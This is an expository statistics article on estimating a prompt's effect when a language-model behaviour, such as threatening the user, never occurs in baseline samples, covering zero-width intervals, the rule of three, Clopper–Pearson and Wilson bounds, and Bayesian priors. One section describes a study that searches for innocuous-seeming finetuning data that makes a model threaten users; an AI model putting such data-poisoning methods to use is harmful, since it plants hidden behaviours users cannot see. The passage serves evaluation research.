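# Reporting a prompt's effect when a language model behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples

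## What a zero count in the baseline does to the measured gap

A language model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different outputs. The rate of a behaviour, such as threatening the user, is the share of outputs that would show it if the model ran on that input without end. To estimate how far a prompt, such as a system instruction, shifts that rate, evaluators draw n0 outputs without the prompt (the baseline) and n1 outputs with it (the prompted condition), keeping everything else fixed. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each output shows the behaviour. The observed shares estimate the true rates, p0 for the baseline and p1 for the prompted condition.

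The gap is the change in the rate between the conditions, and evaluators state it in one of three ways:

- The difference is p1 − p0, in percentage points.
- The ratio is p1 / p0.
- The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio, ln(p1 / p0). Its unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72.

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 outputs in each condition, and the behaviour appears in none of the baseline outputs and 60 of the prompted ones. The estimated difference is 30 percentage points. The estimated ratio is 0.30 divided by zero, so neither the ratio nor its logarithm has a finite value.

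If none of the 200 baseline outputs shows the behaviour, the ratio is infinite. If one does, the ratio is 60 and the log-ratio is 4.09 nats, and if two do, they are 30 and 3.40. The difference only falls from 30 percentage points to 29.5 and then 29. A single borderline decision by the grader can therefore change the ratio from infinite to 60 while changing the difference by half a point.

### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

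A zero count is a sampling zero if the behaviour has positive probability but did not appear in the samples drawn, and a structural zero if the behaviour cannot occur under the settings used.

Structural zeros usually come from decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. The model gives every token a positive probability, so plain sampling can produce almost any text. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p, and discards the rest. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. If every output that shows the behaviour would need a discarded token, the behaviour's rate is exactly zero, and drawing more samples will not change the count.

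For this reason Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, treat the decoding settings and the stopping rule as part of what an evaluator measures. A lower temperature, for example, concentrates probability on the likelier tokens and so defines a different distribution over outputs. The length limit matters too. In one of their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, 99.0% of responses reached a 256-token limit, compared with 9.7% for a 768-token limit. The shorter limit could cut off a behaviour that appears only in the last paragraph of a long answer.

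The evaluator has to look at the settings to tell whether a count of 0 of 200 is a structural zero or a sampling zero. If the zero is structural, an infinite ratio is correct in a narrow sense, though it may describe the decoder more than the model. In the running example, the outputs are independent draws from the model's full distribution, so the zero is a sampling zero and p0 is unknown but positive.

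### What 0 of 200 leaves open

Each baseline output lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p0. The draws are independent, so the chance that none of the n0 outputs shows it is (1 − p0)^n0. The table gives this chance for n0 = 200, along with the gap if p1 were exactly 30%.

| True baseline rate p0 | Probability of 0 in 200 | True difference | True ratio | True log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 29.0 points | 30 | 3.40 nats |
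| 0.5% | 37% | 29.5 points | 60 | 4.09 nats |
| 0.1% | 82% | 29.9 points | 300 | 5.70 nats |
| 0.01% | 98% | 29.99 points | 3,000 | 8.01 nats |
| One in a billion | over 99.99% | 30.0 points | 300 million | 19.52 nats |

If the true baseline rate is 0.1%, a set of 200 samples will contain no occurrences about four times in five. If the rate is one in a billion, the set will almost certainly contain none. A zero count is therefore only about 1.2 times as probable under the second rate as under the first, although the ratio of the prompted rate to the baseline rate is a million times larger under the second, a difference of 13.8 nats. Two hundred samples cannot distinguish these baseline rates, and the size of the ratio depends almost entirely on which one is correct.

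The sample is still evidence against large values of p0. If the true rate were 3%, 200 outputs would all lack the behaviour only about 0.2% of the time. An evaluator can use this to set an upper limit on p0, but no number of zeros gives a positive lower limit, and without one the ratio has no finite upper limit. Medical statisticians have long warned against reading zero events as zero risk; *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

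### Why the usual intervals have zero width

An evaluator who wants error bars will normally reach for the standard error of a proportion. Write p̂ for the observed share and n for the number of samples. The formula is

SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ),

and the usual 95% interval runs from p̂ − 1.96 SE to p̂ + 1.96 SE. Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed.

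In the prompted condition, p̂ = 0.30 and n = 200, so the standard error is 0.032 and the interval runs from 23.6% to 36.4%. In the baseline, p̂ = 0, so p̂(1 − p̂) is also 0. The standard error is therefore zero, and the interval starts and ends at zero.

The formula goes wrong because it uses p̂ in place of the unknown p0, on which the true standard error depends. This is normally harmless, but here p̂ is exactly zero, and a process that never produces the behaviour has no sampling variation, so the estimated standard error is also zero. If p0 were really 0.1%, the true standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the rate itself. The same problem occurs when every trial succeeds. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in model-generated text, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 trials, where the Wald interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0.

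The error also affects the measured gap. The standard error of a difference between two independent shares is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The baseline adds nothing to that sum, so the interval for the difference is 23.6 to 36.4 points, the same as the interval for p1 alone, as though the evaluator had known beforehand that p0 was zero. The harm is modest in this example, since a baseline rate of 0.5% would shift the difference by only half a point.

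When the baseline count is zero, the usual standard error is zero for the baseline rate p̂ but infinite for its logarithm, which the log-ratio uses. The usual approximation for the standard error of ln p̂ multiplies the standard error of p̂ by the slope of the logarithm, 1/p̂, which gives √( (1 − p̂) / (n p̂) ). With p̂ = 0, this divides by zero.

The bootstrap gives a baseline interval of zero width when the behaviour never occurs, even though it doesn't assume a normal distribution. The evaluator draws a new sample of 200 from the 200 observed outputs, with replacement, and computes the share showing the behaviour. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the shares as the interval. Here none of the 200 baseline outputs shows the behaviour, so every resample has a share of zero and both ends of the interval are zero. Drawing more resamples doesn't help,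 because they can only contain outcomes already observed. Bootstrapping the ratio doesn't work either, because every resample has a zero in the denominator.

Zhang and colleagues met this problem in simulations of rare events, where ordinary bootstrap intervals and Student's t intervals can both have zero width. They therefore report a standard error of zero as a fact about the sample, not as proof that the underlying variance is zero.

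### How often the intervals miss

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be about 95%. In the running example, if p0 is 0.1% and n0 is 200, the evaluator sees a zero count 82% of the time (see the table). Each of those samples gives a zero-width Wald interval that misses the true rate. Nearly all the other samples give an interval that contains it, so the coverage of this nominal 95% interval is about 18%.

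Published simulations show a milder failure, because most of them do not focus on rare behaviours. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran the most systematic one for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They then built intervals by several methods, using 10,000 resamples for every bootstrap. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

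The Wald interval and the bootstrap both contained the true rate less often than their stated coverage. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. A Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, which has a nonzero width even when the count is zero, came close to their stated coverage even in small samples.

The 92.5% average is not evidence that 100 samples are nearly enough for a rare behaviour. When true rates are uniform, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so only about 1% of datasets of that size have a count of zero and another 1% have a perfect score. The average therefore mostly reflects rates in the middle of the range, where the Wald interval works tolerably. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, also found the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate of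 the methods compared, but tested only true rates between 50% and 95%. By symmetry, those results also apply to rates down to 5%, but not to rarer behaviours.

Coverage drops much further when the simulated rates come from real evaluations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) took its rates from tests of agents that operate a computer, where success rates fall into two clusters. With three runs per configuration, which is typical in that field, the Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The interval had zero width whenever the three runs all succeeded or all failed.

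Bowyer and colleagues also compared pairs of models using the odds ratio, which is the ratio of the two models' odds, p / (1 − p). The standard exact method gave an infinitely wide interval in 43.5% of comparisons with 3 questions per model, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. These shares nearly match the chance of a zero in the denominator of the estimated odds ratio when true rates are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 (43.8%, 17.4%, 6.3% and 2.0%), so the infinite widths are an ordinary consequence of an empty cell in the data. On real results, they found zero-width Wald intervals for models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, and zero-width intervals from both the Wald method and the bootstrap on a 15-question mathematics competition.

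### A baseline threshold of exactly zero

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) encountered the collapsed bootstrap during a large search for datasets that seem innocuous but make a model show an unrelated behaviour. They used finetuning (further training on a small dataset) instead of the prompt in the running example, but the comparison has the same form. They needed a rule for deciding when a finetuned model showed the behaviour more than the original model did.

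To measure the baseline for each behaviour, they sampled four responses per test prompt from the untouched model, and a grader model scored every response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They then ran a two-level bootstrap with 2,000 replicates, resampling the prompts and then the four responses within each chosen prompt. Their rule required a finetuned model's average score to exceed the upper end of the resulting 95% interval.

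The untouched 1.7-billion-parameter model scored zero on two of the eight behaviours: threatening the user and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. The zeros cover 384 responses to 96 test prompts for the first behaviour and 324 responses to 81 prompts for the second. Every bootstrap replicate and both thresholds were also zero. Top-p truncation cannot explain this, because Ye and colleagues sampled with top-p at 1.0, which discards nothing. Their temperature of 0.6 would make rare outputs rarer but not impossible.

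A threshold of zero is a very weak test, because one response with the lowest nonzero score would raise a finetuned model's average above it. Ye and colleagues therefore also required at least three responses with nonzero scores. That requirement removed 27–28% of the candidate datasets for these two behaviours and at most 1% for the other six.

Suppose the untouched model gives a nonzero-scoring response 0.5% of the time on every threat prompt. It would still produce 384 zeros in a row about 15% of the time. A finetuned model with the same rate, answering each of the 96 prompts once, would exceed the zero threshold by chance 38% of the time, but would give three or more nonzero responses only about 1.3% of the time. The count rule is therefore sensible, although the number three is not based on any estimate of the baseline rate. With hundreds of candidate datasets per behaviour, a few would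 still pass by chance even at 1.3%.

Ye and colleagues added a second requirement for a later release of the collection, after finding that finetuning on ordinary data was enough to reach the threshold for some behaviours. They finetuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary training data and required a candidate to score more than three standard deviations above those models' mean. This controls for the effect of finetuning itself, much as a set of irrelevant prompts would control for the effect of adding any prompt. But if all 40 control models score zero on a behaviour, their mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the three-response rule is again the only real test.

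## The rule of three and Clopper–Pearson bounds on the baseline rate

When a behaviour never occurs in n baseline samples, the Wald interval and the bootstrap interval have zero width, but the probability of a zero count still gives a usable upper limit on the rate. For a behaviour with rate p, that probability is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The evaluator can set the limit at the rate where a count of zero becomes too improbable to be plausible.

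By convention, "too improbable" means a chance below 5%. The limit then solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no occurrences in 200 samples, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the baseline rate p0 is 1.49%. If p0 were higher, the chance that all 200 baseline outputs would lack the behaviour would be below 5%. The bound is exact because it uses the binomial distribution (the distribution of a count in independent draws) instead of a normal approximation, and one-sided because it limits the rate only from above.

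The bound can also be approximated with mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. For 200 samples, 3/n is 1.50%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. The rule gives 12 in 100 for a series of 25 patients.

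Both approximations raise the figure, so 3/n is always larger than the exact bound. Browne calculated the excess in his letter in Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. It is at least 20% for fewer than 9 samples, 7.8% for 20 and a little over 2% for 80. For 200 samples it is 0.9%. *A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examines the rule's validity in small samples and proposes 3/(n + b), where b comes from a Bayesian prior. Browne found by numerical search that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more samples.

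With a computer, the exact formula is just as easy to use, provided the evaluator enters it correctly. Browne's letter mistakenly gave it as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which the printed reply corrected. For 200 samples, the mistaken formula gives 0.026%, which is 58 times too small. A behaviour with that rate would be absent from 200 samples 95% of the time, so a clean sample does not rule out higher rates.

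### One-sided and two-sided limits

The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) extends the same reasoning to any count. Suppose the behaviour occurs x times in n samples, and let α be the permitted error, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer occurrences would have probability α/2. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have probability α/2. Both limits are quantiles of beta distributions (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*), so statistical software can compute them directly.

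When x is zero, "x or fewer occurrences" means none, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is therefore

1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

The lower limit is zero, since no rate makes "zero or more occurrences" improbable.

For a 95% interval, α/2 is 0.025 and −ln 0.025 is 3.69, so the two-sided upper limit is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided bound. With 200 samples, the two-sided limit is 1.83%. Half of the interval's 5% error allowance is for lower limits that lie above the true rate, which cannot happen when the count is zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page of software documentation, therefore puts the effective confidence at 97.5%. GraphPad's software keeps the two-sided calculation to treat zero and nonzero counts consistently, and the page adds that requesting a "90%" interval gives the one-sided 95% bound.

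Papers on language models use both kinds of limit. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a model answer questions selectively while controlling its error rate, assigns all of the permitted error to the upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes lower and upper Clopper–Pearson limits with α = 0.01. In one setting it finds no harmful samples, so the lower limit is zero. With that α and no harmful outputs in n samples, the upper limit is about 4.6/n if it is assigned all of the error and 5.3/n if it is assigned half.

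A paper therefore has to state whether its upper limit is one-sided or two-sided. Otherwise, a reader who sees "95% upper limit 1.83%" cannot tell whether it is a two-sided limit based on 200 samples or a one-sided limit based on about 162.

### How the limits shrink with more samples

The Wilson interval is the main alternative to Clopper–Pearson. Like the Wald interval it uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed share. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors from the observed share. If the observed share is zero, the condition is

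p ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives an upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84). For 200 samples this is 1.88%.

| Samples, none with the behaviour | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided 95% | Wilson, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.0% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.00% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 3.70% |
| 200 | 1.50% | 1.49% | 1.83% | 1.88% |
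| 1,000 | 0.300% | 0.299% | 0.368% | 0.383% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0300% | 0.0369% | 0.0384% |

All four limits shrink almost in proportion to 1/n, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many samples. By the rule of three, an evaluator planning for a one-sided bound of b needs about 3/b clean samples. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that an auditor needs at least 2,995 human-written documents with no false alerts to put the false-alert rate of a machine-text detector below 0.1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean samples, or about 37,000 if the limit is two-sided.

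Drawing 30,000 samples gives that bound only if the behaviour occurs in none of them. If p0 were exactly 1 in 10,000, that would happen only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of no occurrences, p0 can be no higher than about 1 in 134,000. A single occurrence raises the one-sided bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, or from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

An evaluator who sees that one occurrence may want to extend the sample or start again. Mandap and colleagues require the auditor to fix the sample size before seeing any outcomes, because the Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes a fixed n. Someone who keeps discarding sets that contain an occurrence and drawing new ones will eventually get a set with none, whatever the true rate.

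### What 95% confidence means

The 95% is the procedure's coverage, meaning that whatever p0 is, at least 95% of the one-sided bounds from repeated sets of 200 outputs will be at or above it. A zero count gives a bound of 1.49%. This bound is wrong if p0 is higher than 1.49%, but a zero count then occurs less than 5% of the time.

This does not mean that p0 has a 95% probability of being below 1.49%. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 behaviours with 200 samples each, and every one has a true baseline rate of 2%. About 18 of them will have a zero count, and the bound will be wrong for all 18. If every true rate were 0.01% instead, about 980 would have a zero count, and the bound would be right for all of them. The fraction of zero counts with a correct bound therefore depends on how common each rate is among the behaviours tested, which can't be estimated from one behaviour's samples. A credible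 bound does give a probability for p0, but it requires a prior distribution for these rates.

In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins (1998) say that physicists make the same mistake. Feldman and Cousins prefer confidence intervals for publishing results, but stress that these are not statements of belief about the true value.

Eddings, in the other half of Browne and Eddings, suggests an interpretation of the bound that does not depend on repeated experiments. The likelihood of a rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate were true. For a clean sample, the likelihood is highest at a rate of zero, where it equals 1, and falls to 0.05 at the one-sided 95% bound. The bound therefore excludes rates that make the data less than 1/20 as probable as a rate of zero does. For the two-sided 95% limit, the fraction is 1/40.

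The bound is also not an estimate of p0. The same model could have a bound of 13.9% after 20 samples without the behaviour and 0.03% after 10,000, with no change in p0. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a smaller series has a higher limit even if the operation is no more dangerous.

Treating bounds as estimates can reverse a ranking. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour in 0 of 200 outputs and another in 1 of 200. If the evaluator reports 3/n for the first and the observed share for the second, the figures are 1.5% and 0.5%, so the prompt that never produced the behaviour appears to have three times the rate. Applying the one-sided bound to both gives 1.49% and 2.35%, which restores the expected order. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this mixing of methods among the rule's shortcomings, along with pessimism that compounds when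 an analyst combines several bounds. In the article that prompted the letters, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that an upper bound chosen out of caution may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions.

### Clopper–Pearson or Wilson

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever that rate is. The probability is usually higher than 1 − α because counts are whole numbers, so the error probabilities are rarely exactly α/2.

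Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on a guarantee that coverage never falls below the stated level. Feldman and Cousins object to conservatism in general because it makes false hypotheses harder to reject. They think a scientist who wants more than 90% coverage should openly choose a higher confidence level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) observes that practitioners have nevertheless kept using exact intervals, and cites the coverage guarantee as their benefit.

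The argument for the Wilson interval is that its coverage, averaged across all true rates, is close to 95%, as Bowyer and colleagues also found in their simulations, and that it tends to be shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval. Agresti and Coull, commenting on Brown and colleagues' paper, say they prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice.

However, the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply below its average at very low rates. With one occurrence in 200 samples, the interval starts at 0.088%. If p0 is just below that, any set of 200 samples with at least one occurrence gives an interval entirely above the true rate. This happens 16% of the time, so coverage is only 84%, compared with 98.6% for Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues report the same drop for large samples and suggest a modified lower limit that removes it.

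This dispute has little bearing on a count of zero. Both intervals then start at zero, and from 46 samples upward Wilson has the higher upper limit, so Clopper–Pearson, the interval criticised as wasteful, is the narrower one. Brown and colleagues even use the Clopper–Pearson limit at zero to correct the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval they recommend, because its own upper limit is too low there. An evaluator whose baseline count is zero therefore loses nothing by using Clopper–Pearson. Wilson is better for counts in the middle of the range, such as the 60 of 200 in the prompted condition.

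The one-sided Wilson bound is a poor choice when the behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples. It replaces 1.96 with 1.645, which gives an upper limit of 1.33% for 200 samples, below the exact limit of 1.49%. If p0 were 1.4%, a set of 200 samples would contain no occurrences 6% of the time, and the Wilson limit would be below p0 each time.

### Choosing the interval after seeing the zero

An evaluator who planned to report two-sided intervals may switch to the one-sided bound after seeing a zero count, because it is lower and seems to fit better. Feldman and Cousins call this flip-flopping and show that it breaks the coverage guarantee, even though each method is valid by itself.

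In their example, a physicist measures a quantity that cannot be negative, with a normally distributed error. If the result is below three standard deviations, the physicist reports a 90% upper limit, and otherwise a two-sided 90% interval. Suppose the true value is two standard deviations. Then 10% of measurements are so low that the upper limit falls below the true value, and 5% are so high that the interval lies entirely above it. The reported 90% intervals therefore contain the true value only 85% of the time.

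With counts, too, coverage can fall below 95% when the choice of interval depends on the result. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 samples and reports the exact one-sided 95% upper bound if the count is zero, and the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise. If p0 is just above 1.49%, a zero count occurs 5% of the time and gives an upper bound below p0, while a count of eight or more occurs 1.1% of the time and gives a lower limit above p0. Coverage is then 93.9%, the worst case for this sample size. GraphPad's suggestion to request a "90%" interval lowers coverage in the same way if the user follows it only after seeing a zero.

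A loss of about one percentage point is small, but the evaluator can avoid it by choosing the method before sampling and applying it to every count. The one-sided bound is sensible if the main question is how high the baseline rate could be, but it gives no lower limit when the behaviour does occur. The two-sided interval gives both limits, and its upper limit for a sample of 200 with no occurrences is 1.83%.

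Feldman and Cousins offer a third option, a single rule that moves automatically from an upper limit to a two-sided interval. For each candidate rate, the rule ranks every possible count by its probability at that rate divided by its highest probability at any rate. It accepts counts from the highest ratio down until their total probability at the candidate rate reaches the confidence level. The interval contains every candidate rate for which the rule accepts the observed count.

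*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives an example with a known background in which the unified approach gives only an upper limit for small counts and adds a lower limit for counts above seven. *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) says this automatic change has led many experimenters to adopt the method, though it also proposes other cures for flip-flopping. For 0 of 200 at 95% confidence, the unified approach gives an upper limit of about 1.53%, so providing a lower limit for larger counts raises the upper limit at zero very little.

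## Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

To give a probability that p0 lies below a bound, the evaluator has to specify a prior, which is the probability distribution of the baseline rate before sampling. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. The 95% credible bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

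For a rate, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1).

The likelihood of no occurrences in n samples is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying it by the Beta(a, b) prior density adds n to the exponent of 1 − p and leaves the exponent of p unchanged, so the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). With x occurrences, it would be Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b imagined earlier outputs, of which a showed the behaviour and b did not, though a and b need not be whole numbers.

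The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every rate the same density. After 0 occurrences in 200 samples, the posterior is Beta(1, 201) and the credible bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/201), or 1.48%. This equals the one-sided confidence bound for 201 clean samples. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a posterior of Beta(0.5, 200.5) and a bound of 0.95%, about a third lower.

More clean samples raise b but don't change a. When p is close to zero, (1 − p)^(b−1) is almost 1, so the posterior density is nearly proportional to p^(a−1), as the prior density was. The samples rule out large rates, but how the remaining probability is divided between a rate of one in ten thousand and a rate of one in a billion depends only on the prior.

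### What the neutral priors assume

Bayes proposed the uniform prior for complete ignorance in 1763, and Laplace used it in 1774. Bayes seems to have had doubts about it. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, a textbook section, these doubts partly explain why he did not publish the paper in his lifetime.

Choosing a prior is difficult because a prior that is flat on one scale can be steep on another. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gives the scale on which each common prior is flat: the rate p itself for the uniform prior, arcsin(2p − 1) for the Jeffreys prior, and the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), for the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0). There are formal arguments for more than one of these priors. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) notes that the uniform prior has the largest entropy of any continuous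 distribution between 0 and 1, and that the Jeffreys prior comes from the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how much one sample reveals about the rate.

These choices differ greatly for rare behaviours. The uniform prior puts 90% of its probability on rates above 10% and only 0.09% on rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. The table shows how much probability five symmetric priors put on rates below 0.1%, and the bound each produces.

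| Prior | Prior probability that p0 is below 0.1% | 95% credible bound after 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.1% | 1.48% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 2.0% | 0.95% |
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 5.7% | 0.73% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 25% | 0.29% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 47% | 0.0017% |

The Haldane prior is the limit of this series, and it gives no bound. Its density, 1 / (p(1 − p)), has an infinite area, so it is not a proper distribution (one whose total probability is 1). If the behaviour occurs in some samples and not in others, the posterior is still proper and its mean equals the observed share. After n samples with no occurrences, however, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1) / p. The area under this curve from a small rate ε upward grows without limit, like ln(1/ε), as ε approaches zero, so the curve cannot be rescaled to have a total of 1, however large n is.

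Replacing the zeros in a Beta(0, 0) prior with a tiny number only hides the problem. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), the 95% upper bound after 0 of 200 is about 1.5 × 10^−25. Even a single output without the behaviour would give a 98.6% probability that the rate is below one in a million. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argues that such priors are excessively informative, although the literature often presents them as noninformative.

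Jeffreys also proposed a prior that puts probability k on each of the two extremes, never and always, and spreads the rest evenly between them. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) covers the case k = 1/4, where n identical results give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 3) that the result is always the same. After 200 outputs without the behaviour, the probability that p0 is zero is 99%, so the 95% credible bound on p0 is exactly zero. This prior makes sense if the zero could be structural, but not in the running example, where it is a sampling zero.

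### An informative prior for 0 of 167

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that the evaluator should base the prior on real information instead of looking for a neutral one. Their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction.

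The rule of three and the uniform prior both give an upper limit of 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.1%, and moving a towards zero in Beta(a, a) brings the bound arbitrarily close to zero. With fewer patients, the bounds differ more between priors, since the uniform prior's bound rises to 13.3% for 20 patients and 23.8% for 10, while the lowest bounds stay near zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. They add that every symmetric prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which no radiologist would believe of a serious reaction. An evaluator would be just as reluctant to give a 50% probability to an ordinary model threatening users in most of its outputs.

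They set the mean of their own prior at 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times the old agent's risk. Beta(0.042, 27.96) meets both conditions and is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96), and the 95% bound is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

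Much of that reduction comes from the prior, which alone gave a bound of 0.75%. The data are a weak test of the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, because at a risk of 0.15% a series of 167 patients would contain no reactions 78% of the time.

The two stated beliefs, a mean of 0.15% and a 95% point of 0.75%, do not determine the prior. Kerman applied a similar method to another trial and found two beta distributions that fit, and two fit here as well. The second is roughly Beta(0.224, 149), and after 0 of 167 it gives a bound of 0.35%, three times the published 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues varied the prior's strength, a + b, from 1 to 5,000 with the mean fixed, and the bound never exceeded 0.4%. For anyone who accepts the mean, this objection therefore does not affect their conclusion that the bound is far below 1.8%. But the figure of 0.11% depends on which of the two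 priors is used.

### The defence of the uniform prior

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, took the opposite view. By Kerman's account, they criticised priors in which a or b is below 1, especially those close to zero, and showed by example that such priors can dominate samples much larger than a + b suggests. This can happen because, when a is below 1, the density term p^(a−1) rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the prior puts heavy weight on tiny rates before any data arrive. A zero count is most probable at a rate of zero, so it adds to that weight. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) has the smallest a and b of any symmetric beta prior without this peak.

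Kerman's own example supports the criticism. He built the prior Beta(0.042, 29.38) from a trial with 2 adverse events in 1,400 patients, and then supposed that a second trial gave the same result. Even so, 59% of the posterior probability was below the observed rate, although the second trial was almost 50 times as large as the sample the prior represented.

A second argument for the uniform prior is that its bound agrees with the confidence bound. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common noninformative priors only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner conform with the rule of three. If p0 is just above the Jeffreys bound of 0.95%, a set of 200 outputs contains no occurrences 15% of the time, and the bound is then too low. With p0 just above each prior's own bound, this happens 23% of the time for Beta(1/3,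 1/3) and 5.1% of the time for the uniform prior. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, extends the defence to outputs that fall into more than two categories, where he finds that a proposed "overall objective" prior is inadequate if some counts are zero.

Kerman objects that the uniform prior is not neutral either, since it pulls estimates towards one half. With one occurrence in a large sample, the uniform prior gives a 74% probability that the true rate is above the observed share. He proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which makes the true rate almost equally likely to be above or below that share. This argument does not apply to a zero count, because the true rate cannot be below zero. Kerman accepts this, and calls the posterior quantiles in that case "essentially arbitrary" unless the prior is somewhat informative. He suggests only that the probability of a rate below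 1/n should be closer to 1 than to one half. That probability is 90% under his prior and 63% under the uniform one.

The uniform prior is the better choice for a default bound, because a reader who distrusts priors can still accept 1.48% as very nearly a confidence bound. But it is a weak description of belief, which matters when someone uses the posterior for more than an upper limit.

### When a cautious bound gives an incautious answer

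Winkler and colleagues took up the problem because of a medical test. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family needed to know how likely it was that she had the disorder. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is

(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

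The prevalence was about 1 in 250,000, and the test would detect 99.9% of true cases. No healthy baby had tested positive, so the observed false-positive rate was zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.023%. The probability that Casey had the disorder, given a positive test, is 1.7% using that bound (the article prints 0.018) and 100% using the observed rate.

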